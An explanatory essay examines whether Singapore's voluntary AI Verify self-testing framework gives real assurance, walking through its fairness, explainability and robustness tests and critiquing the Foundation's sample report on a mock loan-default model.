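# Voluntary AI self-testing: does it give real assurance? Singapore's AI Verify and the charge of assurance theater

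## What is AI assurance, and what is missing when a company tests itself?

AI assurance means giving people who did not build an AI system good reason to trust its maker's claims about it. Suppose a bank wants to buy a model that scores loan applicants, and the seller provides its own test report. The report gives the model's accuracy on past loans, compares its error rates for men and women, and lists governance steps the seller says it has taken, such as recording where the training data came from. Nobody outside the seller's firm has repeated the tests, and the bank has to decide how much to trust the report.

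The seller's report is probably worth something. The seller knows the model better than anyone else, holds the data, and could lose a customer if the model fails badly in use. But the bank cannot tell from the report whether the past loans resemble its own applicants, whether the seller tried several fairness measures and reported only the most favorable one, or whether there is documentation to support a ticked box. Some governments now give companies free software and checklists for producing such reports. Singapore did so in 2022 with AI Verify, which its government called the first of its kind in the world.

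### What the word covers

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a vocabulary standard for people who build and evaluate systems, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". A claim, in this sense, is a true-or-false statement that sets limits on a well-defined property, and on the uncertainty about it, for a given time and under given conditions. "The model is fair" does not qualify. "Over the next year, among this bank's applicants, the model will wrongly decline creditworthy women at most two percentage points more often than creditworthy men" comes close. Test results can serve as evidence for a claim, but an argument has to connect them to it, with its assumptions stated. The seller's report provides evidence, in the form of error rates on past loans, but no argument that those loans are a good guide to this bank's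 future applicants.

The engineers' definition leaves out whose confidence is at stake. A seller's staff may have excellent grounds for trusting a model but no way to pass them on. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international accounting profession's standard for assurance on matters other than past financial accounts, is stricter. It describes work that raises the confidence of users "other than the responsible party". This work requires at least three parties: one responsible for the thing being examined, a practitioner who examines it, and users who rely on the conclusion. The responsible party may take the measurements itself, and often does, but the practitioner must then gather enough evidence to say whether the measurements contain a material misstatement. By that standard, a seller's report does not provide assurance by itself, because a practitioner still has to examine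 it.

Governments use the word "assurance" more loosely. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* defines it as ways to measure, evaluate and communicate how trustworthy an AI system is. It includes the firms that develop and deploy AI among those who can provide assurance, but gives outside providers a particularly important role in independent verification. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources uses the UK definition in its glossary. By this definition, the seller was doing assurance when it tested its system and wrote up the results.

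A definition between these two suits the bank's problem better. It treats assurance as evidence and argument that give someone other than the maker good reason to trust a claim about a system. The accountants' rule excludes self-testing from the start, while the governments' usage includes any firm that publishes a figure. The middle definition leaves open whether a self-run test can provide assurance, and how much.

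### First, second and third parties

The usual labels for testers come from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that testing, inspection and certification bodies share across industries. Conformity assessment means demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements. It is first-party assessment, or self-testing, when the organization that provides the object carries it out, as when the seller tests its own credit model. It is second-party when someone with a user's interest in the object carries it out, as when the bank runs the model on its own loan records before signing. It is third-party when the tester is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object, such as a laboratory that the seller does not control and that has no use for the model.

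Under these definitions, an outside consultant who works on the seller's behalf and under its control still does first-party work. The standard lists regulators that protect consumers among the organizations that represent users, so a government inspection can count as second-party. The numbering therefore does not rank assessments from worst to best. A bank that tests the model on its own applicants may well learn more than it would from an independent laboratory's certificate based on generic data.

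ISO/IEC also distinguishes independence from impartiality. Independence is freedom from another organization's control or authority, while impartiality is objectivity about the outcome of the assessment. A laboratory that depends on the seller's fees can be formally independent and still have a reason to favor the seller.

Testing something is different from vouching for it. Testing determines a characteristic of an object by a set procedure, and the result can be just a number. An attestation is a statement, following a review and a decision, that the object fulfils the requirements. ISO/IEC calls this statement a declaration when the provider issues it, and a certification when a third party issues it about a product. It has no term for an attestation by a second party, such as a buyer. Accreditation is a third party's attestation that a testing body is competent, impartial and consistent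 in a particular kind of work. Accrediting a laboratory does not mean approving anything it tests. Unless the seller states what error rates were required and that the model met them, the bank has test results but no declaration.

### Four features that people run together

The labels "independent" and "self-certified" describe only who ran a test. A reader also needs to know at least who chose the standard, who checked the result, and who can see it. The bank might reasonably rely on the seller's own test if the bank had chosen the fairness measure, an auditor had rerun a sample, and the seller had handed over every result. It would have much less reason to rely on an outside laboratory's test if the seller had chosen the only measure and withheld two earlier laboratory reports.

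Accountants already ask about most of this. The IAASB tells practitioners to consider who selected the criteria and how much room for bias there is in applying them. It regards an engagement as more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped select the criteria. Users must also be able to find out what the criteria were. If a report covers only part of an organization's activity, the practitioner may need to ask whether the organization left out more significant programs that turned out worse. Publishing only the favorable results is called selective disclosure.

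The table places four common arrangements on all four features. The rows describe typical cases, and particular industries depart from them.

| Arrangement | Who runs the test | Who chooses the standard | Who checks the result | Who gets to see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Verify | The company, on its own system | Singapore's government wrote the framework with industry advice; the company judges what result is good enough | Nobody has to | Whomever the company chooses to show |
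| Supplier's declaration of conformity | The supplier, or a laboratory working for it | Usually a standards body or a lawmaker | Often nobody before sale; a regulator or buyer may ask for the records later | Buyers see the declaration; the test records usually stay with the supplier |
| Paid outside audit | An outside firm that the company hires | Often the company and the auditor together, sometimes a law or a published standard | The auditor checks the company; accreditation, where it exists, adds a check on the auditor | The client first, and others if the client agrees or a law requires it |
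| Government inspection | Public inspectors | Law or regulation | The agency, often subject to appeal | The agency, and the public where the law provides for it |

AI Verify and the supplier's declaration are both first-party, but a supplier who declares that a kettle meets a named safety standard is making a claim that can be false. As launched, the Singaporean framework set no pass mark for its technical tests. The Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify*, an explainer from a think tank on data policy, reports that the pilot version had no thresholds because AI technologies, their uses and the methods for testing them were changing so fast. A company could therefore publish a fairness figure when no one had specified which figures would count as failure, which in ISO/IEC's terms is testing without attestation.

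Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information stated in *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022) that the AI Verify pilot does not define ethical standards or guarantee that a tested system is completely safe or free from risks and biases. The same announcement offers AI Verify to companies that want to demonstrate responsible AI in an "objective and verifiable" manner, but a result can be verifiable without anyone having checked it. The company keeps its data and model inside its own computing environment, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. This protects trade secrets and personal records, but an outsider who wants to repeat a test needs the company's permission.

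External auditors can use the checklist too. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists them among its intended users, alongside developers and internal compliance teams. A bank could ask its seller to bring in an auditor. AI Verify still counts as self-testing because a company may use it alone, and no rule requires it to do more.

### Singapore's arrangement

Two public bodies built AI Verify: the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a statutory board responsible for Singapore's technology and media sectors, and the Personal Data Protection Commission, which oversaw the country's earlier guidance on AI. They released it as a pilot on 25 May 2022, after ten companies, including Google, Microsoft, DBS Bank and Standard Chartered, had tried it or commented on it. Use is voluntary. *An Exploration of AI Evaluation Regimes in Singapore and Worldwide (Part 1)* (Lai,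 Lim and colleagues, 2024) describes Singapore's whole AI governance regime as advisory and non-binding, made up of guidelines and frameworks rather than legislation. On 7 June 2023, IMDA made the software open source and launched the AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit body, to develop the tools further. According to Microsoft's launch announcement, *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation to shape the future of international AI* (2023), the Foundation began with seven premier members: IMDA, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and Aicadium, an AI company owned by the state investor Temasek. More than 50 general members also joined, including Meta and Singapore Airlines. In May 2025, an updated framework extended the checklist to generative AI, which produces content such as text or images.

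The state formally chooses the standard in Singapore, since *About the Foundation* states that IMDA wholly owns the AI Verify Foundation. But industry has a large say. Under the Foundation's membership charter, each premier member appoints one representative, with one vote, to a governing committee that guides strategy and sets the direction of the product roadmap. The committee's proceedings are confidential unless it decides otherwise. Among the seven founding members, this rule gives six votes to companies, several of which sell AI. The charter also specifies that members have no rights under the Foundation's company constitution, so IMDA could presumably overrule them.

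Technical standards bodies everywhere depend on engineers whose employers will be affected by the standards, so industry's involvement in writing one doesn't prove capture. The companies consulted on AI Verify also included banks and an airline, which buy AI as well as deploy it. The people whom a credit model scores are less visibly represented. The participants the Foundation names are companies and one transport authority, with no consumer group. By the accountants' reasoning about criteria, a loan applicant should therefore be somewhat more cautious about an AI Verify report than a bank needs to be.

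Even one of the AI Verify Foundation's founding members saw self-testing as only part of what was needed. In IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*, a vice president of Aicadium calls technical audits and third-party test laboratories an essential component of the AI ecosystem. Aicadium was developing such services at the time, so the remark is partly an advertisement, but it still presents outside testing as needed alongside the toolkit.

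### Where "theater" comes from

The charge that such testing is "assurance theater" adapts "security theater", a phrase the security writer Bruce Schneier coined in 2003 (Schneier, *Entries Tagged "security theater"*). In *Beyond Security Theater*, Schneier (2009) applies the phrase to measures that make people feel more secure without improving their security. His examples include the guard who looks at photo IDs in an office lobby, and the National Guard troops who stood in American airports with no bullets in their guns after the attacks of September 2001.

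*In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) defends some security theater, using the example of a maternity ward that put electronic tags on newborns' ankles to prevent abduction. The United States had about 233 infant abductions over 22 years, or roughly one per 375,000 births. Schneier concluded that the tags served mainly to calm the mothers. He approved because the mothers were more afraid than the facts warranted, and the tags brought their feeling closer to reality. Security theater does harm when it makes people feel safer than they are.

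That defense is hard to apply to AI. The abduction rate was known, so Schneier could tell whether the mothers were too worried or not worried enough. A bank usually has no such figure for a credit model it has never used, so it cannot know whether it trusts the model too little or too much. A report that reassures the bank regardless of the model's quality might make that trust more accurate or less accurate.

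The motives for theater do carry over to AI. In a 2025 paper excerpted on the same blog, John Kelsey and Schneier attribute much of it to unequal information, because people who do not understand security can be reassured by cosmetic measures. They add that organizations often need to show regulators, customers or a court that they did everything possible, even where little was possible. Both apply to a bank buying a credit model. Its loan officers may be unable to judge a fairness metric, and its managers may want evidence on file in case the model goes wrong. Critics of AI audits have a related term, "audit washing", for claiming to be responsible on the basis of a weak or narrow audit.

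Assurance theater is testing that makes people feel assured without giving them good grounds for it. A practice is more than theater if it changes either what an outsider can reasonably believe or what the company does.

The word "reasonably" matters in the first half because a glossy report can reassure a bank's credit committee whatever the model's quality. The committee's confidence is reasonable only if a seller with a poor model would probably have produced a worse report, or none. The second half concerns the seller's own conduct. If the seller finds during testing that its model turns down young applicants merely for having short credit histories, and retrains it, those applicants are better off even if the bank never hears of it. But a bank that has only a favorable report cannot tell that seller from one that ran the same tests and changed nothing.

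## How does a company run an AI Verify test, and who makes each choice?

A company that runs AI Verify makes most of the choices that shape the report. The AI Verify Foundation provides the software, the checklist and the standard wording around the results. The company decides which data to test on, which groups to compare, which fairness measure to show, and how large a gap between groups it will accept.

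AI Verify refers to both a testing framework and a software toolkit. The AI Verify Testing Framework is a list of governance practices that a company checks itself against. The AI Verify Toolkit runs technical tests on traditional AI (models that predict or classify) and combines the results with the company's checklist answers. Companies test generative AI with separate software, Project Moonshot. The AI Verify Foundation's Toolkit tutorial comes with a mock model that predicts whether a loan applicant will default, so the steps apply directly to a credit model like the one the bank is considering.

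### Choosing the report and the data

The seller first decides what the report will contain, which the AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works* calls starting with the "end-goal" in mind. The seller either builds its own report from ready-made components, such as a bar chart of error rates, or picks a standard template. The components determine which tests it must run and which checks it must complete. The standard template for classification models, which sort cases into categories such as "will repay" and "will default", includes three technical tests and checklists for all 11 of the framework's principles. A seller that builds its own report can leave any of these out.

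A bank would therefore do well to ask for the standard template. The Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) reserves the name "AI Verify Reports" for unmodified reports that the Toolkit generates in accordance with the framework. A seller that edits its report can no longer use the name, but the rule doesn't cover what the seller enters into the software.

The seller then supplies its files. The testing dataset contains the records on which the model will make predictions. The ground truth is what actually happened, here whether each borrower repaid. The explainability test also needs a background dataset that represents the population. One file can serve as all three, as it does in the tutorial.

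The Foundation's *Preparation of Input Files* defines a testing dataset as "Any dataset to be used for testing." This does not exclude the training records themselves, on which most models do better than they will on new applicants. A careful seller would test on recent loans that were left out of training. The bank should also ask where the ground truth came from, since a lender only learns whether people repay if it has lent to them.

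### Explainability, fairness and robustness

For traditional AI, the Toolkit's standard templates contain technical tests only for explainability, fairness and robustness. The other eight principles are assessed only through the checklist.

The explainability test estimates how much each input, such as income or age, contributes to the model's predictions. It uses SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which applies a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Suppose the model gives the average applicant a 20% chance of default and one applicant a 40% chance. SHAP divides the extra 20 percentage points between this applicant's income and age. If her income is revealed first, it raises the prediction from 20% to 30%, and her age then raises it to 40%, so each contributes 10 points. If her age is revealed first, it raises the prediction to 25%, and her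 income adds the other 15 points. Averaging the two orders gives income 12.5 points and age 7.5. For the report's chart, the software averages the size of each input's contribution over many applicants, ignoring whether it raised or lowered the prediction.

The seller chooses how many records to sample and what background data to use. The background data determine what counts as an average applicant. The result is a ranking of inputs by their effect on the predictions. The bank might learn that age has a strong effect, and would then have to decide whether that is acceptable.

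For the fairness test, the seller names one or more sensitive features. The tutorial page *7 provide test args* uses gender and race. The software compares the predictions with the ground truth, calculates error rates for each group, and reports the gaps between them. Each sensitive feature must be a column in the test data, so a seller that never recorded its borrowers' race cannot test for a racial gap this way.

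A model can look fair on one measure and unfair on another. For example, a model might assess 100 men, 80 of whom would repay a loan, and 100 women, 60 of whom would. If it wrongly declines 10% of the good borrowers in each group and wrongly approves 20% of the bad ones, its error rates are the same for men and women. But it approves 76 men and only 62 women, and a third of the men it declines would have repaid, compared with 16% of the women it declines. When the groups repay at different rates, no model can make all of these measures equal across them.

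In its guide to choosing a fairness measure, the AI Verify Foundation acknowledges that there are more than 20 metrics and that no model can satisfy them all at once. The Toolkit calculates ten. A short questionnaire called the fairness tree, adapted from an earlier tool named Aequitas, helps the company choose among them. The company first decides whether fairness in its case means equal representation, fewer wrong predictions or more correct ones. It then picks the group whose treatment matters most, such as qualified people who miss out or unqualified people who benefit. Last, it states whether the final decision depends heavily on the model. In the guide's hiring example, the user cares about correct predictions and about qualified candidates getting the job, and a human makes the final decision. For those answers, the tree selects the difference between groups in the true positive rate,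 which is the share of qualified candidates the model correctly picks out.

The company also writes down its reasons, so a reviewer can dispute them. But the guide's table swaps the definitions of the false positive rate and the false negative rate, so a user who relies on it could misread what a chosen metric measures.

The order of the steps matters more. The Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 quick start guide* places the fairness tree after the tests in version 2.0 of the Toolkit, so a seller can see all ten results before it answers the questions that determine which ones the standard report displays. According to another of the Foundation's tutorial pages, *9 select fairness metrics using fainess tree*, a user who is not satisfied with the selected metric can reset the tree and answer again. The bank could reduce this risk by naming the metric in advance or by asking for all ten results.

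Small samples can also make test results unreliable. In the Toolkit's *FAQs*, the Foundation recommends 100 test records and warns that larger samples take longer to process. Suppose 50 of the records describe men and 50 describe women, and the model's true error rate is 20% for both. About a quarter of such samples would show a gap of 10 percentage points or more by chance. A sample this small could also hide a real gap.

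The robustness test compares the model's accuracy on the original records with its accuracy on altered copies. According to the Foundation's *Robustness Toolbox*, the software adds heavy noise to a record until the model gets it wrong, then removes as much noise as it can while the prediction stays wrong. The noise adds stray black and white pixels to a photograph or changes the numbers in a loan record. The seller sets little besides the ground truth. The method is meant for images, and the Foundation advises caution with results for tables of data, such as loan records.

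Financial firms can also use Veritas. According to the Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, AI Verify absorbed it in April 2025 so that financial institutions could meet both a common safety baseline and the testing requirements of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator. Veritas shows how performance and fairness both change as a lender moves its threshold for declining applicants, for example from a 30% predicted chance of default to 20%. The lender can see how much accuracy it would lose in exchange for a smaller fairness gap, but it still chooses the threshold itself.

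### Running the tests locally

The seller installs the Toolkit on a computer with more than 16 gigabytes of memory and runs the tests from a local web page (the portal) or by typing commands. If the seller types commands, the software saves the results to a folder, which the seller compresses and uploads to the portal.

The Foundation's *Getting Started* also explains how to test a custom model without uploading it to the portal. The company runs the test in its own code, converts the results to the Toolkit's format and uploads only the results. This lets a company report on models the portal cannot load, but the bank then has to trust the seller's claim that the results came from the model it is buying.

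### From principle to evidence

The Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI*, in the version released in May 2025, organizes the checklist by principle. Each principle has one or more desired outcomes. Each outcome has processes, which are steps the company should take, and each process has a type of evidence that would show the company took them.

For transparency, for instance, the outcome is that people affected by a system receive the information they need about it. One process under that outcome is to "Inform relevant stakeholders that AI is used in your products and/or services." The evidence is external or internal correspondence documenting this. A seller that sent loan applicants a letter saying a model will score them would satisfy the check and tick "Yes". A seller that regards the bank as its relevant stakeholder might satisfy it with an email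 to the bank, and would also tick "Yes" even though no applicant had been told.

The number of checks has grown since 2023. The table's 2025 columns count the numbered items in the framework document, including its few technical tests. The last column gives the counts on the Foundation's website.

| Principle | What the company should achieve | 2023 Toolkit | 2025, traditional AI | 2025, generative AI | Website |
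|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Tell affected people about the system and its limits | 8 | 12 | 13 | 15 |
| Explainability | Be able to assess what led to a decision | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Reproducibility | Keep records that let someone obtain the same results again | 15 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Safety | Identify and reduce possible harm | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Security | Protect the system and its data from intruders | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
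| Robustness | Keep the system working despite attacks or odd inputs | 7 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Fairness | Avoid unintended and inappropriate discrimination | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Data governance | Manage the quality, origin and lawful use of data | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Accountability | Make clear who in the company answers for the system | 8 | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| Human agency and oversight | Let people intervene and override the system | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
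| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | Consider effects on society and nature | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| **Total** | | **85** | **102** | **104** | **106** |

The website's 106 checks almost certainly belong to the generative version. Seven of the website's 11 counts match the generative column exactly, including those for explainability, reproducibility and fairness, where the traditional list has more checks. The other four differ, probably because the Foundation moved or split some items. The Toolkit's documentation still refers to 85 checks in version 2.0, so a bank should ask which version the seller completed.

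The company answers each check with "Yes", "No" or "Not Applicable" and can add an explanation. In *8. Complete Process Checklist*, the Foundation defines "Yes" as implemented with documentary evidence, "No" as not implemented, and "Not Applicable" as not relevant to the use case. The company decides whether each check is relevant and keeps the evidence. For example, a seller might mark the check on consulting affected communities "Not Applicable" because it never deals with loan applicants, and the bank might reasonably disagree. The instructions tell companies to state their reasons, but in the Foundation's sample report the company gave none for two principles.

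Some checks let the company set the standard. The 2023 checklist set a numerical limit on how much a model's outputs could differ when it received the same input twice. For normally distributed data, the limit was 1.96 standard deviations. The 2025 version replaces this with "the accepted limits of the AI system owner". The change is reasonable for chatbots, which can give two differently worded answers that are equally good, but the new wording also covers credit models, for which a numerical rule made more sense.

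If the bank used the framework itself, other checks would help. A company that relies on another firm's model should build its own test set and assess the vendor's accuracy claim. Here, the bank would test the model on its own loan records, a form of second-party testing.

### Generating the report

The seller selects the model, test results, completed checklists and fairness tree record for the report, and the Toolkit combines them with standard explanations. The sample report gives the ideal fairness gap as close to zero, but doesn't recommend further action if the company considers the gap "negligible and acceptable".

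| Choice | What the company decides | What the Foundation has set |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The standard template or its own selection of components | The contents of the standard template |
| Data | Which records to test on and where the ground truth comes from | File formats and a 4-gigabyte limit |
| Explainability settings | The background data and sample size | The SHAP method and a suggested sample of 100 |
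| Sensitive features | Which groups to compare | Only the advice that these are usually demographic |
| Fairness metric | The answers to the fairness tree | Ten metrics and the tree's questions |
| Acceptable gap | The limit, if any | An ideal of zero |
| Robustness | The test records and ground truth | The method of altering records |
| Checklist | "Yes", "No" or "Not Applicable", and whether its evidence is good enough | The wording of each check and the type of evidence |

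Much of this discretion is hard to avoid. A hospital and a lender need different fairness metrics, and the Foundation cannot know which groups matter in every country where companies use its software. But a regulator or buyer could make several of these choices for a particular use, and AI Verify leaves them to the company whose product is being tested.

### Generative AI

Ten checks in the 2025 framework apply only to generative AI. They cover practices such as labeling AI-generated content, tracing where content came from, and preventing a model from producing child sexual abuse material or information about weapons. Another eight apply only to traditional AI, including one on consulting affected communities about the correct definition of fairness. It is not obvious why a company that uses a generative AI chatbot for recruitment should be exempt from that check.

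The Foundation launched Project Moonshot, its testing software for applications built on large language models, in May 2024. Moonshot runs benchmarks, which are sets of test questions, and supports red teaming, in which testers try to provoke wrong or harmful answers. One of the Foundation's example true-or-false statements is that nasi lemak is an Indian dish of coconut rice with braised chicken. The statement is false because the dish is Malay, and an application that marks it true may have other gaps in its knowledge of Singapore.

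IMDA's Starter Kit gives companies voluntary guidance on what to test. *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*, from Singapore's Economic Development Board, reports that IMDA opened a draft to public comment for four weeks, until 25 June 2025. The draft covered four risks. The Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists them as hallucination (confidently made-up answers), undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts (inputs designed to get around an application's safeguards). After more than 60 companies had commented, IMDA published version 1.0 in January 2026 as *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*. The Foundation now lists a fifth risk, bias in decision making.

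Suppose the bank's chatbot can access customers' account records. To run the data disclosure test described in the Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, the tester connects Moonshot to the chatbot, selects the test and chooses how many prompts to send. A second language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o in this example, judges the responses. Moonshot then calculates a final score and converts it into a grade from A to E.

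A letter grade is closer to a pass mark than anything in the Toolkit's fairness test, but its meaning depends on the number of prompts. If the chatbot leaks data in response to one prompt in 50, a run of 20 prompts would miss the problem about two times in three, even with a perfect judge. A run of 200 would catch it 98% of the time. The Starter Kit recommends interpreting results with confidence intervals, which would help readers see this difference. The company also decides whether its score is good enough. The framework suggests leaving this to relevant stakeholders. Its three examples are the system's owner, the product manager and the risk team, who would normally all work for the company.

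Singapore's guidance now covers AI agents, which can carry out tasks with less human direction. According to the Foundation's *Resource Library*, the *Model Governance Framework for Agentic AI* gained case studies in May 2026. The framework advises companies on managing the risks of agents and stresses that humans remain accountable for what agents do, but it does not produce a score.

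## What does an AI Verify report tell its reader?

Suppose the seller gives the bank its full AI Verify report. The best guide to what the bank would receive is the AI Verify Foundation's 71-page sample, *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023). The sample is dated 6 June 2023, the day before IMDA made the software open source. It covers a made-up seller, ABC Company, and its mock model for predicting whether loan applicants will default.

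Much of the content is filler. The checklist answers repeat in the order "Yes", "No", "Not Applicable", restarting at almost every principle, and each explanation reads "This is a sample elaboration." The figures are therefore not evidence of how real companies perform. But the Foundation's software produces the layout and the standard comments, and a real company using the same template would have received them too.

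### The summary page

A busy credit committee would probably turn to page 4, "Overall completion status", which lists three out of three technical tests as "successfully run", none as "failed to complete" and none as skipped. A test counts as successfully run if the software finished and produced a figure, however bad the figure was. There was no pass mark, so no result could have counted as a failure. The summary shows three out of three even though a standard comment eight pages later suggests that the model "may not be robust".

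The same page shows that, of 85 process checks, ABC marked 32 "Yes", 29 "No" and 24 "Not Applicable". A real company with those totals would be admitting that it had not carried out about a third of the listed practices, and claiming that more than a quarter did not apply to it. A bank might want to know whether that is normal for a credit model, but the sample contains no industry benchmarks. The Ministry of Communications and Information said at the launch in 2022 that Singapore aimed to build them with companies.

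### The test results

The most important number in the report is the model's accuracy, which is 50%. A lender could be right at least that often without reading any applications, by always predicting the more common outcome, so the model is useless for lending. This is easy to miss because the report has no section on accuracy. The 50% appears only as the starting point for the robustness test, with no comment in the standard text.

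The text does discuss the drop in accuracy to 26% after the software altered the records. Page 12 describes the drop as large and suggests ways to make the model more robust. Page 69, in the technical annex, gives the same two figures, followed by the sentence "The performance for both datasets are the same." A buyer who read only the annex would conclude that altering the records had not affected accuracy.

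In any case, readers can learn little about lending from the drop. The bank will never receive an application like the one altered example the annex shows, in which the applicant's age went from 86 to 0 and the gender code from 1 to about 233,600.

The explainability chart is more useful. It ranks the model's eight inputs by their effect on its predictions: loan amount, income, age, gender, race, home ownership, "prior_count", and loan interest. A bank that found a credit model using gender and race would have good reason to seek legal advice. The Foundation's own checklist refers to "sensitive features that models should be prohibited from being trained on". But the comments beside the chart discuss how much of the ranking the company should share, and don't mention gender or race.

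If sharing the list of inputs would compromise intellectual property or confidential information, the AI Verify Foundation suggests grouping them into "more generic categories which are non-sensitive". The Foundation seems to have trade secrets in mind, but a seller could follow this advice by showing the bank a bar labeled "applicant details" in place of gender and race. A regrouped chart would presumably break the rule that only unmodified reports are AI Verify Reports, but a seller could leave the input names out of the files without breaking it, because the software then labels the inputs "Feature 1", "Feature 2" and so on.

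For the fairness test, ABC compared only the two genders. The data also included race, but the report has no racial comparison and no reason for leaving it out. The first measure shown is the false discovery rate, the share of the model's predictions of a given outcome that are wrong. The rate differed between the genders by four percentage points for "class 0" and by one percentage point for "class 1".

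Those gaps look small, but the report doesn't explain which class means default, or whether "gender:0" means men or women. If class 0 means default, the four-point gap concerns people the bank would turn down even though they would have repaid. If class 0 means repayment, the gap concerns bad loans, which mostly hurt the bank. Either way, the bank could not tell whether the model was less accurate for men or for women.

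Small gaps are also less reassuring in a model this poor, because a lender that tossed a coin would wrongly decline good borrowers of both genders equally often. The report gives no margin of error either. Suppose the fairness test used the same 2,500 records as the robustness test, split evenly between the genders and between the two predictions. If the model was wrong half the time for everyone, a gap of four percentage points or more would appear by chance about one time in six.

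At least one of the fairness figures must also be wrong, or the software must calculate something other than what the annex describes. The annex defines the false discovery rate as the share of positive predictions that are incorrect, and the positive predictive value as the share that are correct. These two shares add up to 100% for each gender, so the gap between the genders must be the same size on both measures. For class 0, however, the annex gives a gap of 0.04 for the false discovery rate and 0.026 for the positive predictive value, too large a difference to come from rounding. A careful buyer could notice this, but would need the seller's data to work out which figure to believe.

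The company decides whether a gap is acceptable. If it isn't, the Foundation suggests reviewing the data or the model, or applying a correction afterward. Its text doesn't specify how large a gap should concern a company.

### The checklist

The completed checklist is more than 40 pages long. The type of evidence is most often "Internal documentation", and no entry identifies a document by title, date or author.

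The software also doesn't seem to check whether the answers agree with one another. The same check on verifying data quality appears, word for word, under both reproducibility and data governance. ABC answered "No" the first time and "Yes" the second, and the Toolkit printed both answers without flagging the conflict. The filler presumably caused this, but a real company could easily give conflicting answers if two departments filled in different pages.

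The standard comments depend on the answers the company ticks, with no check against the facts. ABC ticked "Yes" for the single check on social and environmental well-being, so the report includes the statement that "Company has considered the broader implications of the AI system". The report also includes a warning that the company may be unable to explain its model's recommendations, because ABC ticked "No" for explainability. But the model's file name shows that it is a logistic regression, one of the easiest kinds of model to interpret.

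In the sample report, the summary pages list checks marked "Not Applicable" together with the "No" answers, under practices that the company "did not implement" fully, so a company can't use that answer to keep an awkward check out of the summary. For example, ABC marked compliance with data regulations and industry standards "Not Applicable", and the data governance page lists that item by name. A bank could then ask why data regulations would not apply to a company that handles loan applicants' income, gender and race.

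The sample deserves credit for plainly showing bad results that a marketing department would have left out, including 29 admitted gaps, a large drop in accuracy and a chart with race on it. Data Protection Report, a law-firm blog that reviewed the framework and the sample, argues that a company that works through the framework properly will leave a record of how careful or careless it has been. That seems right. A bank that received this report in full would learn that ABC's model is no better than guessing, that it uses race and gender, and that ABC has no process for monitoring bias over time. The report would help the bank see that buying the model would be unwise.

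But the argument depends on the company completing the checklist properly. A careless seller that ticked "Yes" 85 times would have a much better-looking report than a conscientious one that admitted to 29 gaps, and the bank could not tell from the reports which seller had been careful.

### What the bank would still have to ask

Some of what the bank needs is missing even from a complete and honest report.

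| What the bank wants to know | What the sample contains | What the bank could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| How the company chose the test records | The name of a data file | The selection rule, the dates of the loans, and confirmation that none came from the training data |
| How many test runs came before this one | The time of completion (an impossible 12:03:62 p.m.) | A log of every run, including those the company discarded |
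| Whether the evidence behind each "Yes" exists and is any good | A type of evidence, such as "Internal documentation" | The documents themselves, at least for a few checks that the bank picks |
| Whether the tested model is the one for sale | The name of a model file | A digital fingerprint of the file, or a test on the bank's own records |
| Which group the model treats worse | Numbered genders and numbered classes | A key to the codes, and the number of people in each group |

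The question about earlier runs may be the hardest to settle. The AI Verify Foundation lets companies choose which saved results to include in a report. A seller could test on five sets of records and include only the most flattering result, and its report would look just like one from a seller that tested once, even though the single test deserves more trust. The bank can ask for a log of all the runs, but the seller controls that too.

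### The official disclaimers

Singapore's authorities have been open about some of these limits. The Ministry of Communications and Information issued disclaimers about ethical standards and safety when it launched the pilot, and IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* repeats them for the later software. The Foundation's primer, *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit*, explains the disclaimer about ethical standards by saying that there is "no pass or fail".

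Neither disclaimer appears in the sample report. According to its introduction, companies can use the results to demonstrate responsible AI and build trust with stakeholders. People who receive a report from a seller and have never visited IMDA's website are the most likely to overestimate it, and they would not see the disclaimers.

The Ministry of Communications and Information also described AI Verify as validating developers' claims about how their systems perform. It is hard to see which claim the sample report validates, because it contains measurements but no performance claim to compare them with. ABC never states how accurate its model is supposed to be or what fairness gap it promises to stay below.

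Companies can easily leave the disclaimers out of their own publicity. The credit-model seller finbots.ai announced its use of the pilot version in *finbots.ai completes AI Verify, World's first AI governance testing framework & toolkit* (2023). The company was proud to be among the first to "successfully complete" AI Verify. It said its product, creditX, had undergone rigorous testing "to ensure that it is fair, transparent, and accountable", and that this would reassure lenders. The announcement contains no test figures or report.

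creditX may be an excellent product, and its results may have been good. But completing a test that nobody can fail does not show that a model is fair. ABC Company, with a model that is wrong half the time, could truthfully have announced that it had completed AI Verify too.

### Real reports

No full AI Verify report on a real product appears to be public. Web searches up to December 2026 for published reports, a register or repository of them, and companies' announcements of completed tests turned up no such report and no register. The AI Verify Foundation's website is the most likely place to find reports, but its resource library offers guides, tutorials and comparisons with other frameworks, and its frequently asked questions mention no duty to publish a report or file it with anyone. The only report on its *AI Verify Toolkit* page is one the Foundation calls a "dummy report", next to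 testimonials from users.

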